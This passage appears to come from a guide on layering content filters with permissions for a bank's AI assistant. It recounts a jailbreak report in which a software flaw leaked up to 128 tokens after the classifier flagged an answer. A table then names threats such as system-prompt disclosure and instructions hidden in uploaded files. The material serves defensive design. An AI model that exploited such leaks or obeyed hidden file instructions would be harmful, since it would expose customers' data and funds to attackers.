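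The filter won't always be the cause of a failure. In Anthropic's first programme, one report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a mistake in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this mistake.

### Which harms a filter can handle

The bank can usually prevent harmful actions and leaks with permissions. When the text itself is the harm, the bank can often rely only on the model's refusals and the filters, so it has to consider how much harm one miss would do. A filter is enough if a miss would just be embarrassing, but if the bank couldn't accept even an occasional miss, it should remove the feature or give the task to a person. The NCSC similarly advises that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good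 use of a language model.

These decisions also affect false positives. Once permissions protect customer records, the filter no longer has to block every message that mentions another person's account, so the bank can loosen it to let customers ask how to pay a relative.

| Harm at the bank | Can a filter be the main defence? | What should hold if the filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| A rude poem or an off-topic answer | Yes | A way to report the answer |
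| General information about fraud that is easy to find elsewhere | Yes, together with the model's own refusals | No access to the bank's internal material |
| Disclosure of the assistant's instructions | Yes, if they contain no secrets | Passwords and customer data kept out of the instructions |
| A wrong fee | Yes for general questions, using a support check | A link to the fee schedule, and the exact fee shown before the customer confirms a payment |
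| Personal investment advice | No, if one lapse could break the law | Product questions that depend on personal circumstances go to a qualified adviser |
| Copying of internal fraud procedures | No | Procedures kept out of the store that customers can search |
| Disclosure of another customer's address | No | Searches limited to the logged-in customer's records |
| Instructions hidden in an uploaded file | No | No tools or account records available while the assistant reads the file |
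| A transfer that the customer didn't authorise | No | Confirmation outside the chat, with limits that the payment system enforces |
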